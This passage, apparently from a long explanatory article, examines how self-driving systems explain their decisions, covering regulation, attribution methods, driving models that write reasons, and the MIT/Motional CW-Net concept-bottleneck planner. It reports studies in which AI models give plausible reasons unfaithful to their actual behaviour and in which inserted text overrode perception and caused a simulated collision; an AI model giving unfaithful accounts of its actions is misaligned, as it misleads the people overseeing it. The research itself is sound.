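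California has put some of the emergency crews' needs into law. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local officials close an area to driverless cars electronically and require companies to direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the car. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, so companies will probably need to display the car's location, state and passengers before the call connects.

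Each company's plan for emergency crews must also explain how to approach the car safely, check whether it is driving itself, immobilise it, disconnect its power and move it. These are all instructions for action, much like the last column of the table for the police officer.

### What the rules require

California's new reporting rules come close to prescribing an explanation for engineers and regulators. When a car being tested brakes hard on a faster road, its maker must report where it happened, how much speed the car lost and what type of object it detected. If a car braked hard enough in a false stop for tar, the report would therefore show what type of object the software mistook the tar for. Companies must also report every immobilisation in which a person has to retrieve or drive the car, including whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Most of the 1,593 long stops in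 San Francisco would probably not qualify, because the car moved again after a late answer from a remote assistant.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more general duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to describe its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it becomes risky. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

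The AI Act's original timetable applied most high-risk duties from August 2026 and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay makes little difference to robotaxis, because Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to cars or aircraft that need approval under EU vehicle and aviation laws. For those products, the Act only obliges the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Neither car makers nor passengers can assume that the AI Act settles what a passenger should be told.

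IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, is more specific about audiences. It separates users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, and sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group. For users, level 1 calls for documentation and level 2 for interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 provides continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs. A developer can choose a different level for each group, which fits the idea of working back from decisions. But none of the five groups quite matches a firefighter who has to move the car, so a company could score well on the standard and still leave fire crews without the information they need.

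Aviation guidance comes closest to recommending a table like the one above. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that operators need. Under this guidance, developers should define what to explain to operators, when, and in how much detail, based on the urgency of the situation and the operator's needs. Operators should also be able to request more detail. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

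Pilots seem to want something similar. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, who said they needed reasons especially when a system's suggestion differed from what they expected. One described checking whether the hydraulic pressure was in the green range, without interpreting the number. Four pilots are too few to represent the profession, and they worried more about whether AI could handle complicated flights than about its explanations.

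## Choose a method that recovers the system's real reason

A car's explanation can meet everyone's needs but have little to do with why the car acted as it did. A faithful explanation reports what determined the behaviour, while a plausible one only has to convince the person who receives it. The two are especially likely to differ after an unexpected failure, because the real cause may be something no human would guess.

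Suppose the car brakes hard because it mistakes fresh tar for an object. An explanation that blamed a pedestrian on the pavement might satisfy the passenger, but the passenger wouldn't learn that the car has trouble with dark road surfaces, and an engineer who believed the explanation would search the wrong part of the software. Faithfulness to the system's real reason should therefore matter more than speed or readability when choosing a method.

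### Feature attribution

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output, such as braking. Its most familiar form, the heat map, colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced the decision. Software can calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover patches of the image one at a time and record how much the braking changes. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) classify heat maps as post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision.

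An engineer investigating the false stop would probably see a bright blotch over the tar on the map. That narrows the search, but it doesn't show whether the software misclassified the tar as a hole, an animal or a parked car. The map can also be wrong. If a grey square covers the tar, the software may brake for the square instead because it is just as unfamiliar. The braking wouldn't change, so the map would suggest that the tar didn't matter.

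Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among a few named inputs. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, the number in the set is |S|, and v(S) is the braking the software would command if it had only the inputs in S and used typical values for the rest. φᵢ is the average amount of braking that input i contributes, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

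Imagine that the brake controller uses only the distance to the reported object and the speed at which the car is closing on it:

| What the controller knows | Braking, as % of maximum |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10 |
| Distance only | 30 |
| Closing speed only | 20 |
| Both | 90 |

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

Distance: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 20) = 45

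Closing speed: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 35

The user would see two bars, which add up to the 80-point rise from 10 to 90. The bars don't show that most of the braking came from the combination of distance and closing speed. Distance alone adds 20 points and closing speed alone adds 10. The other 50 appear only when the object is both near and approaching fast, and the formula splits them equally between the two bars.

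More seriously, both bars describe an object that didn't exist. They correctly explain why the controller braked after it received the report, but the fault was in the perception software that sent it. Assuming typical values can also create combinations of values that never occur on a road, and the controller's responses to them still affect the average. Exact calculation also soon requires a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have over a million combinations.

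*Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to braking in a driving simulator. Distance to the vehicle in front, relative speed and time to collision mattered most, and lane position mattered little. However, the researchers calculated these values for a second model trained to imitate the brake commands. Such a model can be accurate in ordinary traffic but differ from the original in rare situations, where it had few examples to learn from.

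One of their controllers combined learned software with a safety rule that took over in risky situations. It seemed to brake for much the same reasons as the hand-designed controller it had learned from, but in one simulated town the safety rule caused much of the resemblance. An engineer who saw only the bars could have credited the learned software with good decisions that came from the safety rule.

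### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that would have altered the action:

Minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the software's choice of action, and d measures how different the two inputs are.

Suppose the car brakes whenever the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds. At 15 metres a second, with the imaginary object 30 metres ahead, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The car would not have braked if the object had been 37.5 metres away, or if the car had been travelling at 12 metres a second. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer weighs metres against metres per second. Both explanations are true, but a passenger who heard the one about speed might conclude the car had been going too fast.

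A search over the camera images would be more useful here. The software could lighten the tar until the car drove on, then show the engineer the original and altered scenes side by side. If nothing else in the scene changed, this would be strong evidence that the darkness of the tar caused the stop, because the test ran the real driving software. But an unrestricted search may find tiny, scattered pixel changes that no real road would produce. Those changes would reveal a weakness in the software without explaining what happened on the road.

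Making a realistic change takes a lot of work. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from driving footage to see how models would respond. They had people rate three editing tools, chose one that also removed shadows and reflections, and corrected the outlines of the objects by hand. They then discarded any edit that left a clue, such as the red glow from a removed car's tail lights. For one model, they had to edit about eight frames per object on average. This is practical for an engineer who has a week to find the fault, but not for a remote assistant who must answer within seconds.

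### Explanations from goals and beliefs

Some agents choose their actions using goals, beliefs and preferences that a programmer wrote. An explanation can list the ones that led to the choice. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) shows how this works for belief-desire-intention agents, whose plans form a tree with goals above and actions below.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from a colleague's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it picked up the card, the program climbs the tree from that action and collects:

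- the goal above it, which is to get kitchen coffee
- the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative, such as Ann being out
- the preferences between options that were still available, such as the kitchen over the shop

This produces six items. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program drops everything that applies equally to both cards. The two remaining items are that its own card was available and that the agent preferred it. Winikoff calls this question contrastive because it compares a real action with an alternative, whereas a counterfactual question concerns something that didn't happen.

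A rule-based car could explain the false stop in the same way. The explanation would cite the car's goal of avoiding a collision, its belief that an object was in its lane, and the cyclist alongside who ruled out changing lanes. The passenger would see a short sentence almost immediately. It would be faithful to the rules because it cites the conditions that selected the action.

The explanation would also be false about the road. The rules contain no information about why the perception software reported an object, so the explanation would present the software's mistake as fact. Designers can reduce this problem by naming the source of each belief, as in "the camera software reported an object ahead". Preferences need similar care, because Winikoff's method infers that the agent preferred the option it took over the other available options, but in an edge case the programmer may never have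 compared them.

The greater limitation is that many driving models have no such rules to read. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the industry's shift towards end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. One compromise is a learned planner that chooses its path using concepts people can understand, as the Motional test car did.

### Reasons from models that drive and talk

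Other models produce explanations in ordinary language. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo as models that can produce both written reasoning or commentary and a path for the car.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The model writes a short reason, then generates a rough path in the same way. A separate decoder, which also receives the reason, turns the path into 64 positions covering about six seconds.

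NVIDIA tried to make its driving model's reasons causal. For each training clip, annotators chose driving decisions from a fixed list and recorded only factors that were visible beforehand and had influenced those decisions. This excluded irrelevant remarks about sunny weather and supposed causes that appeared later in the video. Further training rewarded the model when its path matched its words, which raised a measure of consistency between the two by 37%.

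After the false stop, the passenger might read that the car had slowed for an object ahead. That explanation could be wrong, because a model that has learned which reasons usually accompany braking can produce a familiar one that doesn't apply. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5 generated the explanation that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

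Natural-language explanations may not be faithful, even though Atakishiyev and colleagues class them as intrinsic, meaning built into the model. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, points out that some models compute the words and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the words. Their designers have a practical reason to do this, since lengthy reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Even when the path could depend on the words, the model may learn during training to compute the path directly from the images.

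### Do the words affect the driving?

The most direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues ran this test on four driving models, keeping the camera images the same. They might change a reason for nudging left into one for nudging right. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, then compared the remaining change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

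Changing the text's meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5 the most, but even then the path moved at most 19% as far as it did with blank cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected the models AutoVLA and ORION much more than changing its meaning did (about 16% versus 3%).

The 19% figure is hard to interpret because it represents an average shift of 0.64 metres, and nudging right instead of left might require a change of only a metre or two. The researchers' other result looks worse for Alpamayo 1.5. When its reason mentioned left or right, its path ended on the matching side in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance would predict. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

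Part of Alpamayo's poor score may come from bends in the road, where judging a path by its endpoint can count a correct statement as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the model's reason was to nudge left, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it.

Yu and colleagues took account of the road and had people judge 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons. Fifty were unreliable, usually because they mentioned something the scene didn't support. In 26 of the other 100, the path didn't follow the reason. That left 74 of the 150 cases, just under half, with both a reliable reason and a path that matched it. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate in everyday driving could be quite different. The model did best on routine driving, with 61 of 75 lane-keeping reasons judged reliable,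 and much worse on lane changes, with 16 of 42.

Even a perfect match between a system's words and actions wouldn't prove that the words caused the actions. *ORION* (2025) gave examples of the model's path following its reasoning, and called the model's interpretability surprising. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also found that ORION's words and actions usually agreed. They then gave the model one of its own reasons for braking at moments when it hadn't produced that reason, which shortened its planned path over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The words and the path had agreed because both responded to the same images.

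Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its stated reasons in these tests. On an empty simulated road, it travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds when the researchers inserted a reason to brake for a car. On an empty suburban route, its own reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced those reasons with one for accelerating, it completed the route every time. The stated reasons here were false about the road but apparently reflected why the model stopped.

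That influence can be dangerous. When the researchers inserted text saying the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it still stopped for a car blocking its lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a close link between words and actions makes explanations more faithful but lets mistakes in the words affect the driving.

They also warn that the simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training footage. This probably weakened the cameras' influence and exaggerated that of the words, which may be why Manalu and colleagues found a weaker link using real footage. The model may also rely more on its words in unfamiliar surroundings, but neither experiment tested this directly.

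In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on rare hazards by editing fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Depending on the model, its reason and its path were both correct responses to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in only 4.5% to 7.6% of scenes. The best result came from a model the team had trained to give reasons that fitted both the scene and the path, but the difference was only about five scenes against three. An AI model judged the responses, and the driving models had never trained on generated images, so the exact rates on real roads could differ.

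### Evidence from language models in general

Language models that don't drive have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and others that hints in a question could shift models' answers by up to 36% without appearing in their reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), which tested models by altering their reasoning, found that in most failures the model took inconsistent positions within its response. It also found that accuracy was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, so a good driving record wouldn't show that a car's explanations were faithful.

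Better-written reasons don't guarantee a closer link to the evidence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used written rationales to train models that handle both images and text. The models' average score for grounding their reasons in the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and agreement between reason and decision rose from 90.3% to 99.1%. But the models' sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence behind those reasons fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

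The effect of training by reward may depend on what earns the reward. *RFEval* found that it could make reasoning less faithful, and Foutter and colleagues found that it often improved Alpamayo's paths even when its reasons stayed the same or got worse. But Nguyen and colleagues found that words affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly as they affected the earlier R1 version. They credit training that rewarded agreement between words and actions, though Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data.

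### When a plausible explanation is good enough

Explanations that aren't guaranteed to be faithful still have practical advantages. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, point out that lay people can't easily make sense of even an interpretable model, but may benefit from a plain-language account of its output. A system can also produce language quickly. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for the whole system, during which the car in the example would travel 1.5 metres. That speed depends on the model's size and the car's computer, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats computing power and delay as constraints on what a vehicle can run.

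A language model can also answer follow-up questions. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA had released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. It produces paths and reasons, and also answers questions about images. A remote assistant could ask such a model whether the supposed object had moved, which a heat map can't show.

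A mismatch between the car's stated reason and its planned path can help to detect danger. When Yu and colleagues judged a reason reliable, 27% of the paths that contradicted it were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. Their best automated monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the car's plan, though a plan that matches may still be unsafe.

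The main argument against relying on these explanations is that people are least able to check them when they need them most. A passenger can't inspect the perception software, and a fluent answer may discourage further questions. Follow-up answers don't solve this, because they come from the same model and may be just as unfaithful. A wrong reason can also be worse than none, since it leads the passenger to doubt the wrong ability.

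This argument is strongest for passengers and weaker for engineers, who can treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by removing the tar and running the software again. Remote assistants are in between, because they can compare the explanation with live video but have little time. For both passengers and assistants, it is safer to take the facts from the car's logs and use the language model only to phrase them. "The camera software reported an object ahead" is less informative than a full account of the car's reasoning, but the logs can confirm it.

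| Method | Faithfulness | Speed | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Partial: shows where the software was sensitive, but not what it took the tar for | Fast for pixel sensitivity, slower when covering patches | Engineer |
| Shapley values | Good for the chosen inputs if calculated on the real software, weaker on an imitation | Fast for a few inputs, but the work doubles with each one added | Engineer or accident investigator |
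| Counterfactual search | High for the change tested, if the altered scene is realistic | Slow: many runs, often with careful editing | Engineer or accident investigator |
| Goals and beliefs | High for the rules, but repeats any false belief | Almost immediate | Passenger or remote assistant, if it names the source of each belief |
| The driving model's own words | Varies by model and situation, with no guarantee | About a tenth of a second in NVIDIA's test | Engineer, as a hypothesis; passenger or remote assistant only after a check against the logs |

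## A worked example: a test car that showed its driver why it stopped

The explanation a driving model gives may have little to do with how it chose its path. One way to avoid this is to design the software so that it can't choose a path without using the reasons it gives. Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional did this in a test car by adding what they call the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to the car's planner. They published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. As the car drove, its safety driver could see a screen with percentages for concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle".

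### How the original planner chose a path

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Perception software gives the planner a description of the objects around the car. The planner then works in four steps:

1. It generates 146 candidate paths. A set of rules produces 143 smooth ones, and a network that predicts how road users will move adds three more.
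2. It turns each path into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises that path in that scene.
3. A final layer converts each embedding into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving.
4. The planner picks the path with the highest score and passes it on towards the car's controls.

The scoring comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from examples of their behaviour, in this case 80 hours of expert driving. An engineer can see that one path outscored another, but nobody can tell why by reading an embedding.

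### How CW-Net adds the concepts

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones and leaves everything before it unchanged. The first new layer is a classifier that turns each embedding into readings for eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version. The second is a scoring layer that receives only those readings.

One version had concepts for turning left, turning right, going straight, stopping, driving slowly, being at an intersection, approaching a stopped vehicle and being within 3 metres of another vehicle. The other had concepts for cyclists, pedestrians, traffic lights and pickup zones, among others. In both versions the planner chooses its path by this formula:

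τ̂ = arg max R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))), for i = 1 to 146

In the formula, h is the summary of the scene and τᵢ is one candidate path. E combines them into an embedding, C turns the embedding into concept readings, and R′ turns the readings into a score. The arg max is the path with the highest score, written τ̂.

The concepts cause the decision because they are the only input to R′, which never receives the scene, the path or the embedding. Two paths with identical readings get identical scores, however different they look on a map. The scene can change the planner's choice among the paths only by changing a reading.

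Researchers call this layout a concept bottleneck. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, gives the example of a network that identifies a room from readings such as "indoor" and "bed". If the network detects a bed that isn't there, a person can set that reading to zero and get a corrected answer.

The two new layers learn together by reducing the average of two penalties, which engineers call losses:

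Total loss = ½ × (concept loss + path loss)

The concept loss is high when the classifier's readings don't match the labels on the training scenes. If there is a stopped vehicle ahead, a reading of 90% gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and a reading of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. The path loss is high when the scoring layer gives a low probability to the path that the original planner chose. Because the target is the planner's choice rather than a human driver's, CW-Net also learns to copy the planner's mistakes, which are what people need explained.

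In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. But about a fifth of the original planner's simulated drives from a standstill involved a collision. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, one of the researchers, describes it as an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps".

### Three surprises on a test track

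The team drove the car on a private track with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher on board. The screen showed a map of detected objects, the planned path and the concept readings for that path. The researchers set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something odd. When it did, the driver said what they thought was happening and predicted what the car would do if the situation changed.

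The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high reading for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver steered the car farther away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car set off again, which it shouldn't have done if the zone had been stopping it. The researchers concluded that the planner had been stopping for the parked cars.

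At another spot the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again, and the car stopped in the same place.

The two stops were also very similar in detail. On a measure where smaller numbers mean closer curves, the concept readings differed by 7.37 and the speeds by 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes that contained a stopped vehicle, and had braked as drivers do in those scenes. The explanation therefore correctly described why the software braked, although it misdescribed the road.

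In the third case, the driver approached a cyclist many times and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, and the driver assumed that it had recognised the cyclist. But the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began to hand over control at lower speeds.

A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but that nobody had configured the planner to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system, which brakes when a collision is imminent, had stopped the car.

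This was the most dangerous of the three failures and the only one in which the car appeared to succeed. A driver who judged the car by its behaviour would have trusted it more after every test. The low reading was the only sign on the screen that something might be wrong.

### Did the concepts cause the stops?

The parked-car case is the weakest evidence for CW-Net, because the car wasn't using the causal design at the time. The researchers had kept the original scoring layer to determine the path and run the concept classifier beside it on the same embeddings. The classifier's readings had no effect on the path, so they were post hoc explanations. Kenny and colleagues disclose this in their methods section and argue that the parallel design is simpler, and that such explanations often work well even though they may be less faithful.

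The version of CW-Net in the car that day had no concept for pickup zones, so the screen couldn't have shown one as the reason for the stop even if the driver's theory had been right. The evidence against that theory came from moving the car.

That test has a problem too, because another piece of software could have caused the stop. Lab2Car, the program that sat between the planner and the controls, treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and calculates a safe and comfortable path from it (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024). When objects are close, it can limit how far forward the car may go. It might therefore have held the car beside the parked vehicles, in which case moving away from them would have released it. Comparing the planner's path with Lab2Car's would show which of them stopped the car.

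Lab2Car also limits what CW-Net can explain in general. The concepts determine which path the planner picks, but the car may not follow that path closely. In simulations with a different planner, Heim and colleagues found that Lab2Car's full safety settings cut front collisions to 8 per thousand scenarios, from 57 when the car simply tracked the planner's path. In the cyclist tests, the backup system braked for a reason that no concept reading recorded, which contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it.

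### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

A reading can be a cause of the decision and still have a misleading name. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each reading to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, a problem researchers call leakage.

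Suppose one candidate path continues and another stops. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" is 90.1% on the first and 90.4% on the second, so a screen that rounds to whole numbers would show 90% for both. During training, the 0.3-point difference might have come to indicate which path the original planner would choose, for reasons unrelated to stopped vehicles. The scoring layer would then select the stopping path because of that difference, but the concept's name wouldn't explain why.

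CW-Net's labels give a reason to suspect leakage. They describe types of scene, such as being at an intersection, and the car is at the intersection whichever path it considers. If all 146 paths carry the same labels, as the paper's description suggests, a perfect classifier would give them all the same readings, so their scores would tie and the planner would have no basis for choosing. Any differences in score would then have to come from the classifier's departures from the labels. That would also explain how so few concepts could reproduce the original planner's driving so closely.

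*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that when a model leaks, people can't interpret a reading as the probability that the concept is present. CW-Net's readings were hard to interpret regardless of leakage. When choosing clips for a later study, the researchers counted "Approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 50% but "Close to another vehicle" only above 94%. A driver who saw 80% for both would need to know that only the first counted as active.

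Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models often need some leakage when their named concepts don't cover everything relevant to the task. Eight concepts certainly don't cover everything relevant to driving. Espinosa Zarlenga tests whether a model uses its concepts properly by correcting them by hand and seeing whether its decisions improve.

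To test whether the phantom vehicle caused the stop, an engineer could replay the scene with "Approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero on every path and see whether the planner still chose to stop. Removing the cone ruled it out, but didn't separate the effect of the phantom vehicle from that of other readings, such as "slow" or "stop", that might have contributed.

The scoring layer makes those contributions hard to work out. According to Knab and colleagues, designers of concept bottlenecks often use a simple weighted sum for this layer so that people can see how much each concept counts, but CW-Net uses a small neural network. The screen also showed readings only for the winning path, although a path wins by comparison with 145 others.

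### What 23% precision means

The researchers checked the classifier on recordings that they had kept out of its training. Its average precision, the share of positive readings that were correct, was 23%. Its average recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 77%. If a single concept had exactly these scores, then for every 100 real cases:

Correct detections: 100 × 0.77 = 77

All detections: 77 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 335

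False detections: 335 − 77 = 258

That is more than three false detections for each correct one, but performance varied widely between concepts. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, driving slowly scored 0.82 and cyclists scored almost zero. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls CW-Net's explanations accurate, which is misleading if readers think it means that they correctly describe what is on the road.

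Kenny and colleagues reply that inaccurate concepts are often the most useful, because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn. This is convincing for engineers, since a false reading that affects the score is a fault whose source they can look for. It is less convincing for drivers, who may stop paying attention to a screen that so often shows things that aren't there. The researchers also expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more cleanly, but they didn't test this.

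The near-zero score for cyclists also makes the cyclist reading hard to interpret, because a classifier that almost never detects cyclists would give a low reading whether or not the planner had information about them. The driver couldn't tell whether the planner lacked that information or the classifier had never learned to recognise it, and the researchers found out only by checking what data the planner received.

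The driver was still right to slow down, because slowing down does little harm and not doing so would have risked hitting someone. But the classifier's score on the held-out recordings was already a warning. An engineer who investigated it before the track tests might have found the missing data without driving towards a cyclist.

### Did the explanations help other people?

To find out whether the drivers' experience was typical, the researchers showed replays of the three track events to nine Motional drivers, engineers and test specialists, and to 30 members of the US public recruited online. For each event, participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. They rated their confidence in both answers and explained the prediction in their own words. They then watched the same replay with the concept readings added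 and answered again.

The readings improved the mental models of eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. The researchers counted a mental model as improved if the person switched to the correct reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one. People who improved also tended to make better predictions. Their written answers also moved closer to the true causes, as judged by GPT-5. Among the experts, though, the link between better written answers and better predictions fell just short of statistical significance.

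These results probably overstate how much people learned. Everyone saw the clip without readings first, and nobody saw it twice without them, so some of the improvement could have come from watching it a second time. Participants also had only two reasons to choose from, so someone who saw "Approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen could pick the matching answer without understanding much about the planner.

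A second online study did have a control group. Of the 99 people who remained after attention checks, 51 saw concept readings and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead, so that both groups had a similar amount to look at. Both groups watched clips from public roads in Las Vegas, six with surprising events and six with ordinary ones. After each clip the screen went blank and they answered six questions with two options each. Four were about what information the software was using (perception), one about why the car acted as it did (comprehension), and one about what it would do in a changed situation (projection).

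The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means the people with concept readings did better. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 |
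| Projection | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.29 means that the average person with concept readings did better than about 90% of the control group. For projection, it was about 73%. The perception result is the least impressive, because the questions were about what the software was using and the screen nearly listed it. Projection matters most to a driver who has to decide whether to take over, and it improved less but still substantially.

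None of the differences for ordinary events was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They conclude that the explanations helped in surprising situations without doing harm in routine ones, though the comprehension result casts some doubt on that.

People with concept readings understood ordinary driving worse, by about half the typical spread of scores. If the readings had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time with groups of this size. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but above the threshold of about 0.8% that applies when six comparisons share that 5%. The difference may be a fluke, since each clip had only one comprehension question. But false readings could plausibly confuse people when nothing unusual is happening, and most driving is ordinary, so researchers should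 check this in a larger study.

Another weakness of the public-road clips is that a person was driving. The planner was too experimental to control the car in traffic, so a safety driver drove by hand while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's failures on the track, such as braking for no apparent reason. When participants were asked why the car had braked, they were explaining a decision by the planner that had not controlled the car. No cyclists appeared in the new recordings, so the researchers used pedestrians instead.

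To support the clips, Kenny and colleagues report that the concept readings had much the same distribution on public roads as on the track, even though the tests were more than a year apart and used different cars and software. This is good evidence that the classifier behaves consistently, but weaker evidence about what the planner would have done if it had been in control.

### What the tests leave open about safety

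None of the studies measured whether explanations prevented crashes or led drivers to take over sooner. The closest evidence is that the driver in the cyclist tests handed over control at lower speeds, but no comparison driver did the same tests without the screen. The online participants could answer after the clip had finished, and they had no car to control.

The researchers' claims are fairly modest. In the MIT News interview, Kenny emphasised that real-time readings let people test a car during deployment and give engineers data to improve it. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept. According to the website, drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them.

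The team had that time on the track because it could repeat a test as often as it liked, while a driver approaching a cyclist in traffic gets only one attempt. For now, CW-Net is best suited to this kind of testing, where trained people can use a reading to identify a possible cause, change something and drive again.

The studies also don't establish that concept readings are the best thing to show a driver. The researchers compared them only with speed and steering data or with no explanation, and say they know of no other method that builds explanations into this type of planner. A much simpler message might sometimes work better. In the cyclist tests, a notice that the backup system had braked would have alerted the driver to the problem after the first stop.

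## Recognise the unfamiliar case and admit uncertainty

CW-Net reported a stopped vehicle on an empty stretch of track because it could only describe the scene with concepts it had learned. Most explanation methods have a similar weakness because engineers usually build them from the same ordinary data as the driving software, so both can fail on the same edge case. A system therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations, and its designers need a way to tell people about them.

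### Why explanations get worse in edge cases

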